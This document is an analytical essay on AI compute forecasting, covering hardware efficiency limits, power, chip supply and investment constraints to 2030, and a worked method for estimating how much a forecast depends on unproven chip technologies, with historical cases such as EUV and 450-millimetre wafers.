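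The target combines a tenfold gain from algorithms and models, 20-fold from silicon and fivefold from whole systems. Hardware in the broad sense, meaning silicon and systems together, therefore contributes 100-fold, or 58 per cent a year for a decade. The paper doesn't derive these factors from specific devices. It forecasts chips for shorter number formats, wider high-bandwidth memory, 3D packaging and better compilers in the first two to five years. For years six to ten, it forecasts photonic processors, analog in-memory computing, dense 3D chips, materials beyond conventional silicon, and quantum processors for specialised tasks. The last tenfold gain is therefore due in the same years as the unproven technologies.

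Better software and scheduling could supply some of the gain without any new device. Chen and colleagues say that deployed systems often run at 5 to 20 per cent of their capacity, and they want large clusters to sustain at least 60 per cent. Going from 20 to 60 per cent would be a threefold improvement. The 20-fold gain from silicon is harder to account for. TSMC claims a 2.3-fold gain in energy efficiency between its N3 and A12 processes, so circuit design, shorter number formats and better use of the silicon would have to supply a further gain of nearly ninefold.

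The thousandfold figure is unsuitable as a hardware growth rate in forecasts because it measures "intelligence per joule", which the paper describes only loosely as capability per unit of energy. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and each operation used the same energy, the energy needed for a fixed capability would fall 1,000-fold in a little over six years without any improvement in hardware. The paper allows for only a tenfold gain from algorithms over a decade, well below that rate, which suggests that its figure measures something different.

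### Whether computing costs will flatten

The essay *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* takes the opposite view, predicting that progress in chips will end in perhaps 30 years. It argues that the industry has already tried most of the plausible ideas and that breakthroughs are becoming rarer. Unconventional computing would be worth a fortune to anyone who made it work, but many companies have tried and failed. The essay calls optical computing the most promising candidate, because one component can carry many signals at once, but is not optimistic about it.

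These are opinions, and the author admits uncertainty. A reader objected that much of the essay amounts to arguing that somebody would have found a better method by now if one existed. That argument would have been wrong about many earlier improvements in chips. It is stronger against technologies that have had decades of effort and funding, such as analog computing, than against those that few people have tried to manufacture.

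Earlier predictions have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk predicted that 3D designs would improve transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, and that specialised chips would add up to another tenfold in speed. TSMC's main new process for 2028 increases density by about 20 per cent. The article also warned that slow memory might limit the growth of training compute to threefold by 2030. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, so it passed that limit in less than a year. Developers bought more chips, split the work among them and used faster memory than the ordinary kind the article had assumed.

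The two sides disagree mainly about the second half of the century, when Cotra's forecast needs several more orders of magnitude of improvement. They are closer on the next decade than their headlines suggest. Even the sceptical essay allows for more than 25 years of further innovation in semiconductors. At Cotra's rate, 25 years would bring a 1,000-fold gain, which is within the energy limit. A forecaster can reasonably expect specialised silicon to keep improving until mid-century, since the energy limit leaves plenty of room. Continuing the trend beyond that requires one of the alternatives to work at a cost nobody has yet shown.

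Prices could also keep falling for a while after the technology stops improving. The essay points out that other manufacturers would catch up with the leaders in about ten years, reducing profits, and that owners could use the same chips for decades. Suppose an H100 lasted 15 years instead of five and its price fell from $30,000 to $6,000. Including $9,000 of electricity, it would do three times the computation for $15,000, compared with $33,000 for the original five years. Performance per dollar would rise 6.6-fold, a one-off gain equal to nearly seven years of progress at Cotra's rate. Electricity would then make up 60 per cent of the cost, so further savings would depend mostly on cheaper power.

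## Checking how long spending and algorithmic progress can carry the growth

At today's growth rates, a halt in hardware progress would push back a forecast date by only a few months. Suppose effective compute must rise 1,000-fold before transformative AI is affordable. With threefold annual algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the rise takes 2.6 years. Without the 1.43-fold annual hardware gain, it takes 2.9 years.

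The same halt in hardware progress matters far more once spending and algorithmic progress slow. If spending grows 20 per cent a year and algorithmic efficiency 50 per cent, the 1,000-fold rise takes 7.3 years with the hardware gain and 11.8 without it. The slowdown raises hardware's log share from 13 to 38 per cent. How much a forecast relies on new chips therefore depends on how long developers can keep raising their budgets and improving their algorithms.

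### What the 2030 studies found

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimates the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow, and concludes that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
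|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time to process each batch of data | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. It left open whether companies would pay for such a training run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

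Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, came to a similar conclusion. It projects training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 on clusters that cost around $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts. It treats investment as the largest uncertainty.

Neither study gives much support to a forecast of fivefold annual growth through 2030. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, that rate leads to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP in 2030, which is close to the top of the range Epoch AI estimated power supply would allow and eight times the 2 × 10^29 FLOP it judged feasible. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 would take growth of only 3.3-fold a year.

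### Power

The 2024 estimate of power demand started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

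For supply, Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. It guessed that the company with the most AI capacity might control a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run. That run would use about 8 gigawatts, or 26 per cent of the capacity available for AI.

A later white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. It estimates the growth in power demand by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in training time. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and training time 1.15-fold, power demand grows 2.8-fold. The paper does not examine in detail whether utilities could meet this demand.

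This forecast also assumes that hardware will keep becoming more energy efficient. If efficiency improved by only 10 per cent a year, the rate that Dally attributes to manufacturing alone, the same run would need 3.3 times as much power after five years, raising the upper estimate from 16 gigawatts to more than 50.

Supply has grown quickly so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That would exceed the 8 gigawatts the 2024 study allowed for one training run in 2030, though OpenAI also needs capacity for experiments and serving users.

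The cost of power is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Epoch AI estimated that power for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. Delays are harder to avoid. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten, and new US power plants have recently waited five years on average to connect to the grid. Generating power at the data centre avoids some of this waiting.

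### Chips, memory and packaging

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, and the speed of each chip by 44 per cent a year. Together, these would increase the computing power sold between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI also correctly predicted that memory and packaging would limit chip production.

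Supply was still tight in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, so developers who rented got 23 per cent less compute for the same money. But production kept expanding. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page shows Broadcom doubling the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters.

AI has more room to expand in logic than in memory or packaging, because AI chips took only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025. But if the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per unit of silicon rises 1.35-fold, as Dean assumes, AI needs about 1.85 times as much silicon each year. Epoch AI expected the output of advanced wafers to grow by only 5 to 20 per cent a year. At these rates, AI chips would use all of it by 2029 or 2030. After that, the computing power produced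 could grow only as fast as manufacturers add factories and designers get more from each wafer.

There should still be enough chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Buyers had acquired about 20 million by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, spending then stays flat until 2030, and price-performance rises by 8 per cent a year, the central estimate for planned chip technologies, the total would reach about 215 million by the end of 2030. If price-performance instead rises by 49 per cent a year, it would reach about 450 million. Neither total subtracts retired chips.

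No developer would have all of these. The 2024 study's share of 26 per cent for one run now looks high, because OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If it put 80 per cent of that into a single run, it would be using about 10 per cent of world capacity. Ten per cent of 215 million is just over the 20 million required, so planned technologies would be only just sufficient for a run of this size if spending stayed flat. Ten per cent of 450 million is more than twice the requirement.

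### Data and latency

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest training set known in 2024. Efficient training increases a model's parameters in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images and video might raise that limit tenfold.

Developers can also use models to generate training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1's reasoning training started from tens of millions of human-written tokens and produced trillions more. For a large run, generating the data might take as much compute as the training itself. That would halve the compute left for training, which would set a developer back by about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. On this view, a shortage of human text makes runs more expensive but doesn't stop them. The evidence is strongest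 in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, and it is unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

Latency limits the size of a training run because the run processes batches of data one after another. If data centres across the US need 0.11 seconds to exchange results after each batch, a 300-day run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Delays between chips inside a data centre set a somewhat lower limit, with a low end of 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Even if training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would not reach that low end until around the end of 2030.

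### How quickly one run would fill the world's capacity

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two rates cannot both continue indefinitely, because a training run cannot use more chips than exist.

The second figure measures sales, but installed capacity is what limits a training run. Capacity tripled in 2025, while sales are now growing 2.5-fold a year. Capacity grew faster partly because sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. If sales keep growing at their current rate, capacity will eventually grow at that rate too. The largest run's share of capacity would then double every year if runs stayed the same length.

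*AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity while it is in progress. The time before its share reaches a given limit is:

Years = log (limit ÷ 2.5%) ÷ log (annual growth of the share)

The share's yearly growth factor is the growth factor of training compute divided by those of capacity and training time. The table uses the two limits from the chip calculation, 10 and 26 per cent.

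| Annual growth | Growth of the share | Years to 10% | Years to 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute 5-fold, capacity 2.5-fold | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Training compute 5-fold, capacity 3-fold | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Training compute 4-fold, capacity 2.5-fold | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Training compute 6-fold, capacity 2.5-fold | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| As in the first row, but runs 15% longer each year | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

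Counting from 2025, the largest run would reach the lower limit in 2027 or 2028 and the higher limit between 2028 and 2030. After that, the compute for the largest run could grow only about as fast as the world's capacity, unless its developer secured a larger share of that capacity or trained for longer.

Longer training runs have already contributed a good deal to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Multiplying this by the past 1.4-fold annual growth in training time gives 4.6-fold, close to the observed growth in training compute. But a developer that trains for too long risks being overtaken by a rival that starts later with better algorithms. Epoch AI and EPRI expect training time to grow by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, which would reduce the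 growth in training compute at a single site to about 3.8-fold a year. Developers can exceed this by linking several sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model.

The leading companies face a similar limit on their total compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start at 20 per cent, quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, and have about 80 per cent of it within five years. In late 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

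A developer can also move compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that this could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years. The shift would leave less compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms.

### Construction and lead times

Larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning an AI model and releasing it.

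Longer lead times slow growth if investors wait to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035.

The five-year delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, so adding one year per tenfold step would cause a delay of only about two years. Epoch AI gets five years because the delays accumulate, which makes the result sensitive to how often investors stop and wait. The essay is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of uncertainty contrasts four months with eight. Some projects also go much faster than usual, such as xAI's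 first Colossus data centre, which the company completed in 122 days.

Spending has not slowed yet. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Sites under construction are a better guide to the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so most sites that could open by January 2028 are already under way. The largest one planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.5 million at the largest site in November 2026. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Doubling every seven months would have given 6 million by then. Some companies may be building larger sites that are not yet public, but planned sites may also open late.

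### Whether companies can pay

Company finances are already under strain. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of five large cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) with their operating cash flow. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone* reports that spending was growing about 70 per cent a year and cash flow about 23 per cent, so spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that this had happened by the second quarter.

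Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, for example, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose 30 per cent (The Next Web, 2026). Analysts raised their forecast of AI capital spending in 2026 from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to the same source.

If the five companies' spending and cash flow are both $730 billion in one year and each continues on its trend, the companies will need about $340 billion of outside money the following year and $1 trillion the year after. FactSet (2026) reports that they are turning to debt, share sales and large leases. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares. The five companies remain very profitable, so they can probably borrow for some time, but lenders would have to provide rapidly growing sums for spending to stay on its present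 trend.

Suppose spending instead grew only as fast as cash flow. If price-performance improved by 49 per cent a year, the computing power sold would grow 1.8-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold, and hardware would account for two-thirds of the growth on a log scale. If price-performance improved by 8 per cent a year, computing power sold would grow only 1.3-fold.

### Whether revenue could keep spending rising

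The case for continued growth in spending is that AI revenue is also growing very fast. *AI in 2030* points out that if the revenue of leading developers keeps growing two- to threefold a year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, about what the largest clusters would cost. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster, from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly approached $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. If it tripled every year from there, it would be about $400 billion in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2029.

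In the longer term, the possible market is the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. AI that took over a tenth of their work at the same price would bring in $6 trillion a year, enough to justify several trillion dollars of investment. But a forecast of transformative AI can't assume this revenue from the start, because developers would need very capable AI to earn it and, according to the forecast, more compute to build that AI. Developers therefore have to earn enough from each generation of models to persuade investors to fund the next.

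Once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's AI compute, their growth would depend on total production, and the spending required becomes very large. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, close to 1 per cent of world output. If new compute is to grow fourfold a year and price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, spending must rise 2.7-fold a year, reaching $7 trillion in 2029. If price-performance improves by only 8 per cent a year, spending must reach $14 trillion. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

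Progress would continue even if growth slowed, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, and each year's money buys better ones. But forecasters should treat fivefold annual growth after about 2030 as a consequence of AI already transforming the economy, not as an independent reason to expect that it will.

### What a compute slowdown would do to algorithms

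Slower growth in compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect. It measures capability by the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI agent completes at a given success rate. At a 50 per cent success rate, it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

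The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. In it, λ sets how strongly more experiments speed up the improvement, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

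Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate stays constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

The researchers also argue that F is a power law, meaning that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. If γ is the exponent of that law, and training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then:

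growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms, so on logarithmic axes the horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute, at the same slope in both families. They measured the Llama models' horizon directly, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other values from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation within the families, and 94.9 per cent after they corrected for models trained on more or less data than their size called for.

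The results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they support only the first equation. The forecast depends just as much on whether experiments drive the discovery of better algorithms, and comparing models that share an algorithm cannot show this. The researchers describe the evidence as limited.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's reported spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Because of this slowdown, AI agents would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. By the same reasoning, the delays will be shorter if the length of task that agents can complete grows faster before 2028 than it did on average from 2019 to 2025, because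 agents will then pass more milestones before the slowdown.

The delays could also be longer. The fitted line levelled off slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

This forecast assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Suppose that after 2028 spending grows 20 per cent a year and price-performance improves 40 per cent a year, so compute grows 1.68-fold a year. If price-performance instead improved 8 per cent a year and spending growth stayed the same, compute would grow 1.3-fold a year, half as fast on a log scale. The time horizon would then also grow half as fast.

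Hardware has this large effect because cheaper computation lets developers afford both larger training runs and more experiments. If the model is right, hardware accounts for 22 per cent of the growth in effective compute, measured in logs, the same as its share of the growth in training compute. The earlier figure of 13 per cent is lower because it leaves out hardware's effect on algorithmic progress.

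### Whether AI researchers could remove the limit

The second equation has no term for researchers, so hiring more of them or using AI to do their work doesn't affect progress in the model. The model therefore rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their forecasts would apply only until such an acceleration began.

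In an appendix, they replace E with a combination of compute and research labour L:

E^(1−α) × L^α

They use estimates for OpenAI of about 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ ÷ β. Hiring makes little difference if the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, because halving the growth rate of compute still reduces the growth rate of the horizon by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the main model.

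AI researchers could have a much larger effect, because their number could grow far faster. If research labour grew tenfold a year while compute stayed constant, the same equation implies that algorithms would become 10^(0.95 × 0.67), or about 4.3, times as efficient each year, which is faster than the usual threefold estimate. But this version of the equation assumes that extra researchers can always make up for a lack of experiments. If some ideas have to be tested in large training runs, a growing number of AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips.

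Tom Davidson, who also wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, addresses this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He considers it one of the strongest arguments against a software-only acceleration, but concludes that there is a good chance compute bottlenecks would not prevent one. He presents the piece as a rough research note and is less confident in it than in his other work. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against his conclusion, since most of the gain they estimated appears only in large training runs, which are expensive to study.

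If Davidson is right, algorithms could keep improving rapidly on chips that companies already own, and failures in new hardware would have little effect on a forecast's date. If experiments remain the bottleneck, a forecast that extends past 2030 depends on either much better chips or spending that only a transformed economy could support.

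## Calculating how much a forecast depends on unproven hardware

If a chip technology fails, the forecast date may slip by a few months or by decades, depending on how much of the projected hardware gain the technology was supposed to supply and how fast spending is still growing and algorithms are still improving. The delay is simple to calculate, but it is harder to judge how likely the technology is to arrive on time, and past chip technologies are only a rough guide.

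### The procedure

1. Fix the date and the compute target, and list the growth in spending, hardware and algorithms that the forecast assumes by then.
2. Estimate the hardware gain that technologies in volume production or scheduled for production will supply by that date.
3. Divide the projected hardware gain by this figure. Call the result the unproven hardware gain.
4. Calculate its log share of the growth in hardware, in training compute and in effective compute.
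5. Remove it and work out when effective compute would reach the same target.

If H is the projected hardware gain, G the gain from step 2 and U the unproven gain, then:

U = H ÷ G

Log share = log U ÷ log (total growth)

Delay = log U ÷ log g

Here g is the annual growth of effective compute after the original date.

### A worked example for 2026 to 2036

Suppose a forecaster expects the largest training run to grow from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 to about 10^31 in 2036. The inputs below are illustrative.

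| Illustrative input | Annual growth | Gain by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.4-fold | 29-fold |
| Part from technologies in production or scheduled | 1.28-fold | 12-fold |
| Unproven part | 1.09-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Spending, first four years | 3.5-fold | 150-fold |
| Spending, last six years | 1.3-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Algorithms | 3-fold | 59,000-fold |

Spending and hardware together raise training compute about 21,000-fold, and algorithms bring the growth in effective compute to about 1.2 billion-fold. The assumed growth in spending would be hard to achieve, because a run that cost $500 million in 2026 would cost about $360 billion in 2036, roughly half of what analysts expected for all AI capital spending in 2026.

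| Growth in | Log of unproven gain ÷ log of total | Unproven share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.382 ÷ 1.461 | 26% |
| Training compute | 0.382 ÷ 4.321 | 9% |
| Effective compute | 0.382 ÷ 9.092 | 4% |

A forecaster can therefore truthfully describe the same dependence as 26 per cent or 4 per cent, so a reader needs to know which total the share refers to. Even the smallest share corresponds to a large loss, because without the unproven gain the 2036 run would reach only 4.3 × 10^30 FLOP, 59 per cent less than planned.

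### How long the delay would be

After 2036, the developer has to make up a factor of 2.4 through whatever is still growing. The table assumes that spending keeps rising 1.3-fold a year.

| What closes the gap | Annual growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alone | 1.3-fold | 3.4 years |
| Spending, and algorithms at 1.5-fold | 1.95-fold | 1.3 years |
| Spending, and algorithms at 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 0.65 years |

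These figures assume no hardware progress after 2036. If hardware kept improving 1.28-fold a year, the longest delay would fall from 3.4 years to 1.7. But TSMC has given dates only for processes through 2029, so it is safer not to count on that rate in the late 2030s.

The delay depends heavily on how fast spending grows. If spending grew only 10 per cent a year and algorithms did not improve, the delay would be 9.2 years. Spending growth and hardware progress may also slow together, because chip companies pay for research out of their sales. If AI companies stopped raising their budgets, some of the unproven technologies might fail for lack of money.

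The middle row is a sensible default for the 2030s. The shortest delay is justified only if threefold algorithmic progress lasts another decade. The delay could nearly double if algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

### Forecasts that run for thirty years

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, it improves about 24,000-fold in 30 years. If technologies in production or scheduled still supply only 12-fold of that, the remaining gain of about 2,000-fold, or 75 per cent of the total on a log scale, depends on unproven hardware. Without that gain, the forecast would be delayed by 29 years if only spending grew, by 11 years if algorithms also improved 1.5-fold a year, and by nearly six years if they improved threefold a year.

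Holding the proven part at 12-fold is a strict assumption, since manufacturers will announce many more processes before 2056. But a 24,000-fold gain would exceed what the energy limit on digital chips allows, so at least part of it would need a different kind of hardware.

Asterisk describes two scenarios that show the same effect over a shorter period. In one, chip speed rises by two orders of magnitude by 2030 and then stops rising. In the other, three-dimensional designs allow it to keep rising, for a total increase of five orders of magnitude by 2040. On a log scale, 60 per cent of the growth in the second scenario comes after 2030, when progress stops in the first.

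### Using the range for planned technologies

The 12-fold figure in the example is generous, because announced chip technologies support a gain of only about 1.6-fold to 4-fold by 2036, or up to 9-fold with 4-bit training. The table shows the same calculation with these figures and the other inputs unchanged.

| Gain from planned technologies | Unproven gain | Share of hardware | Share of training compute | Share of effective compute | Delay, spending alone | Delay, algorithms at 1.5-fold | Delay, algorithms at 3-fold |
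|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (low) | 18-fold | 86% | 29% | 14% | 11.0 years | 4.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 2.1-fold (central) | 14-fold | 78% | 26% | 13% | 10.0 years | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 4-fold (high) | 7.2-fold | 59% | 20% | 9% | 7.5 years | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 9-fold (high, with 4-bit training) | 3.2-fold | 35% | 12% | 6% | 4.5 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 12-fold (example) | 2.4-fold | 26% | 9% | 4% | 3.4 years | 1.3 years | 0.65 years |

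In the central case, more than three-quarters of the hardware gain has no identified source. Much of it could still come from ordinary engineering and unannounced processes, without any exotic device. The table gives the delays if none of this gain arrives, so they are upper limits for the given growth rates.

### Planned and actual dates of past technologies

Chipmakers' past plans give some idea of how much of the remainder to expect. The best-documented delay is in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, recounts that the industry's roadmap in the mid-1990s called for a new printing method by 2005. In 1997, EUV LLC, a consortium led by Intel, aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. By the mid-2000s, ASML and its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon were promising production machines by 2009. ASML shipped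 its first production system in 2013, and the first products made with EUV reached customers in 2019.

Expectations for EUV were still too optimistic late in its development. In 2012, the president of TSMC Europe, quoted in New Electronics, expected its problems to be fixed within two years. The first products came in 2019. That was 22 years from 1997 instead of the planned seven, 14 from 2005 instead of four, and seven from 2012 instead of two, so each wait was three to four times as long as planned. Part of the gap exists because the plans were for working machines rather than finished products, but even the first production system took 16 years from 1997.

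The cost of EUV machines also rose. According to VerWey, suppliers quoted $15 million to $20 million per machine in 2001. ASML's first preproduction system cost $120 million in 2010, and by 2023 the price had reportedly reached $350 million. A forecaster who had guessed the date correctly could still have overestimated how much EUV would reduce the cost of computing.

FinFET transistors reached the market more easily. They took more than a decade to get from the laboratory to the factory, but they arrived almost on time once Intel had scheduled them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated them in the late 1990s, and Intel showed its own version in 2002. In May 2011, Intel announced volume production by the end of that year, and the first processors went on sale in April 2012.

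Factories never adopted 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of the 300-millimetre wafers now in use. Semiconductor Engineering reports that chipmakers expected the larger wafers to cut costs by 30 per cent, which would have given buyers 1.43 times as much silicon per dollar. Cadence cites cost models with a smaller saving of 20 to 25 per cent. TSMC (2008) announced an agreement with Intel and Samsung to have a pilot line ready in 2012. The companies later aimed for pilot lines by 2016 and volume production by 2018.

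Intel pulled back from the 450-millimetre wafer project in 2014 and TSMC did so two years later, according to SemiWiki. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that a leading equipment analyst considered the project "probably dead for another five to 10 years". The obstacle was mainly commercial. Only a few chipmakers could afford the new factories, so equipment companies would have had too few customers to recover their development costs.

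The end of Dennard scaling was a different sort of failure, because a trend stopped and no new machine was involved. While the trend lasted, chipmakers could lower a transistor's voltage as they shrank it. Shrinking every dimension 1.4-fold cut the energy of each switch 2.7-fold, combining a 1.4-fold cut from lower capacitance with a twofold cut from lower voltage. A chip could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times as fast without using more power. Without the lower voltage, energy per switch falls only 1.4-fold, so twice as many transistors use about 1.4 times the power even at the old speed.

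Keast (2006) calculated that lowering the voltage from 5 volts to 1 had reduced power 25-fold. He expected voltage to fall only from 1 volt to 0.5 over the next 15 years, which would reduce power at most fourfold. He also noted that processor speeds had stalled for the first time in 35 years.

The industry had planned for clock speeds to keep rising. Its 1999 roadmap, as reported by Design & Reuse, projected 2.5 GHz in 2002, 3.5 GHz in 2004 and 4.15 GHz in 2005. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, ahead of the roadmap, and then stopped raising clock speeds. A forecaster who checked the trend against past clock speeds would have seen no problem until the year it ended. But Intel's Gelsinger had already warned in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that power was a fundamental limit on the existing approach.

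| Technology | Date of plan | Planned date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 1997 | Machine in factories in 2004 | First production system in 2013, products in 2019 |
| EUV | Mid-2000s | Production machines by 2009 | As above |
| FinFET (Intel) | 2011 | Volume production by end of 2011 | Products on sale in April 2012 |
| 450 mm wafers | 2008 | Pilot line in 2012 | Abandoned |
| 450 mm wafers | Later revision | Volume production by 2018 | Abandoned |
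| Clock speed | 1999 | 4.15 GHz in 2005 | Stalled at 3.8 GHz in 2004 |

### Turning the record into probabilities

A forecaster can get a rough probability by counting how many past technologies delivered their promised gain within ten years of a manufacturer's first plan or demonstration. Of FinFETs, EUV, 450-millimetre wafers and the planned clock speeds, only FinFETs did, nine years after Intel showed its version, which gives a rough probability of one in four.

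With so few cases, Laplace's rule gives a less extreme estimate than the raw fraction:

Probability = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The result is 2 ÷ 6, or 33 per cent, but it depends heavily on which cases are included. In 2003, Intel announced that it would begin production in 2007 with a new insulating material for its transistors, known as high-k, and it met that date. Immersion lithography, which prints through a layer of water, went from a serious proposal in 2002 to volume production by about 2007. Adding these two cases gives three successes in six and a probability of 50 per cent. People also remember spectacular failures better than routine successes. The record therefore supports a probability of about a third to a half for an important technology that manufacturers have demonstrated but not scheduled, though the true uncertainty is wider.

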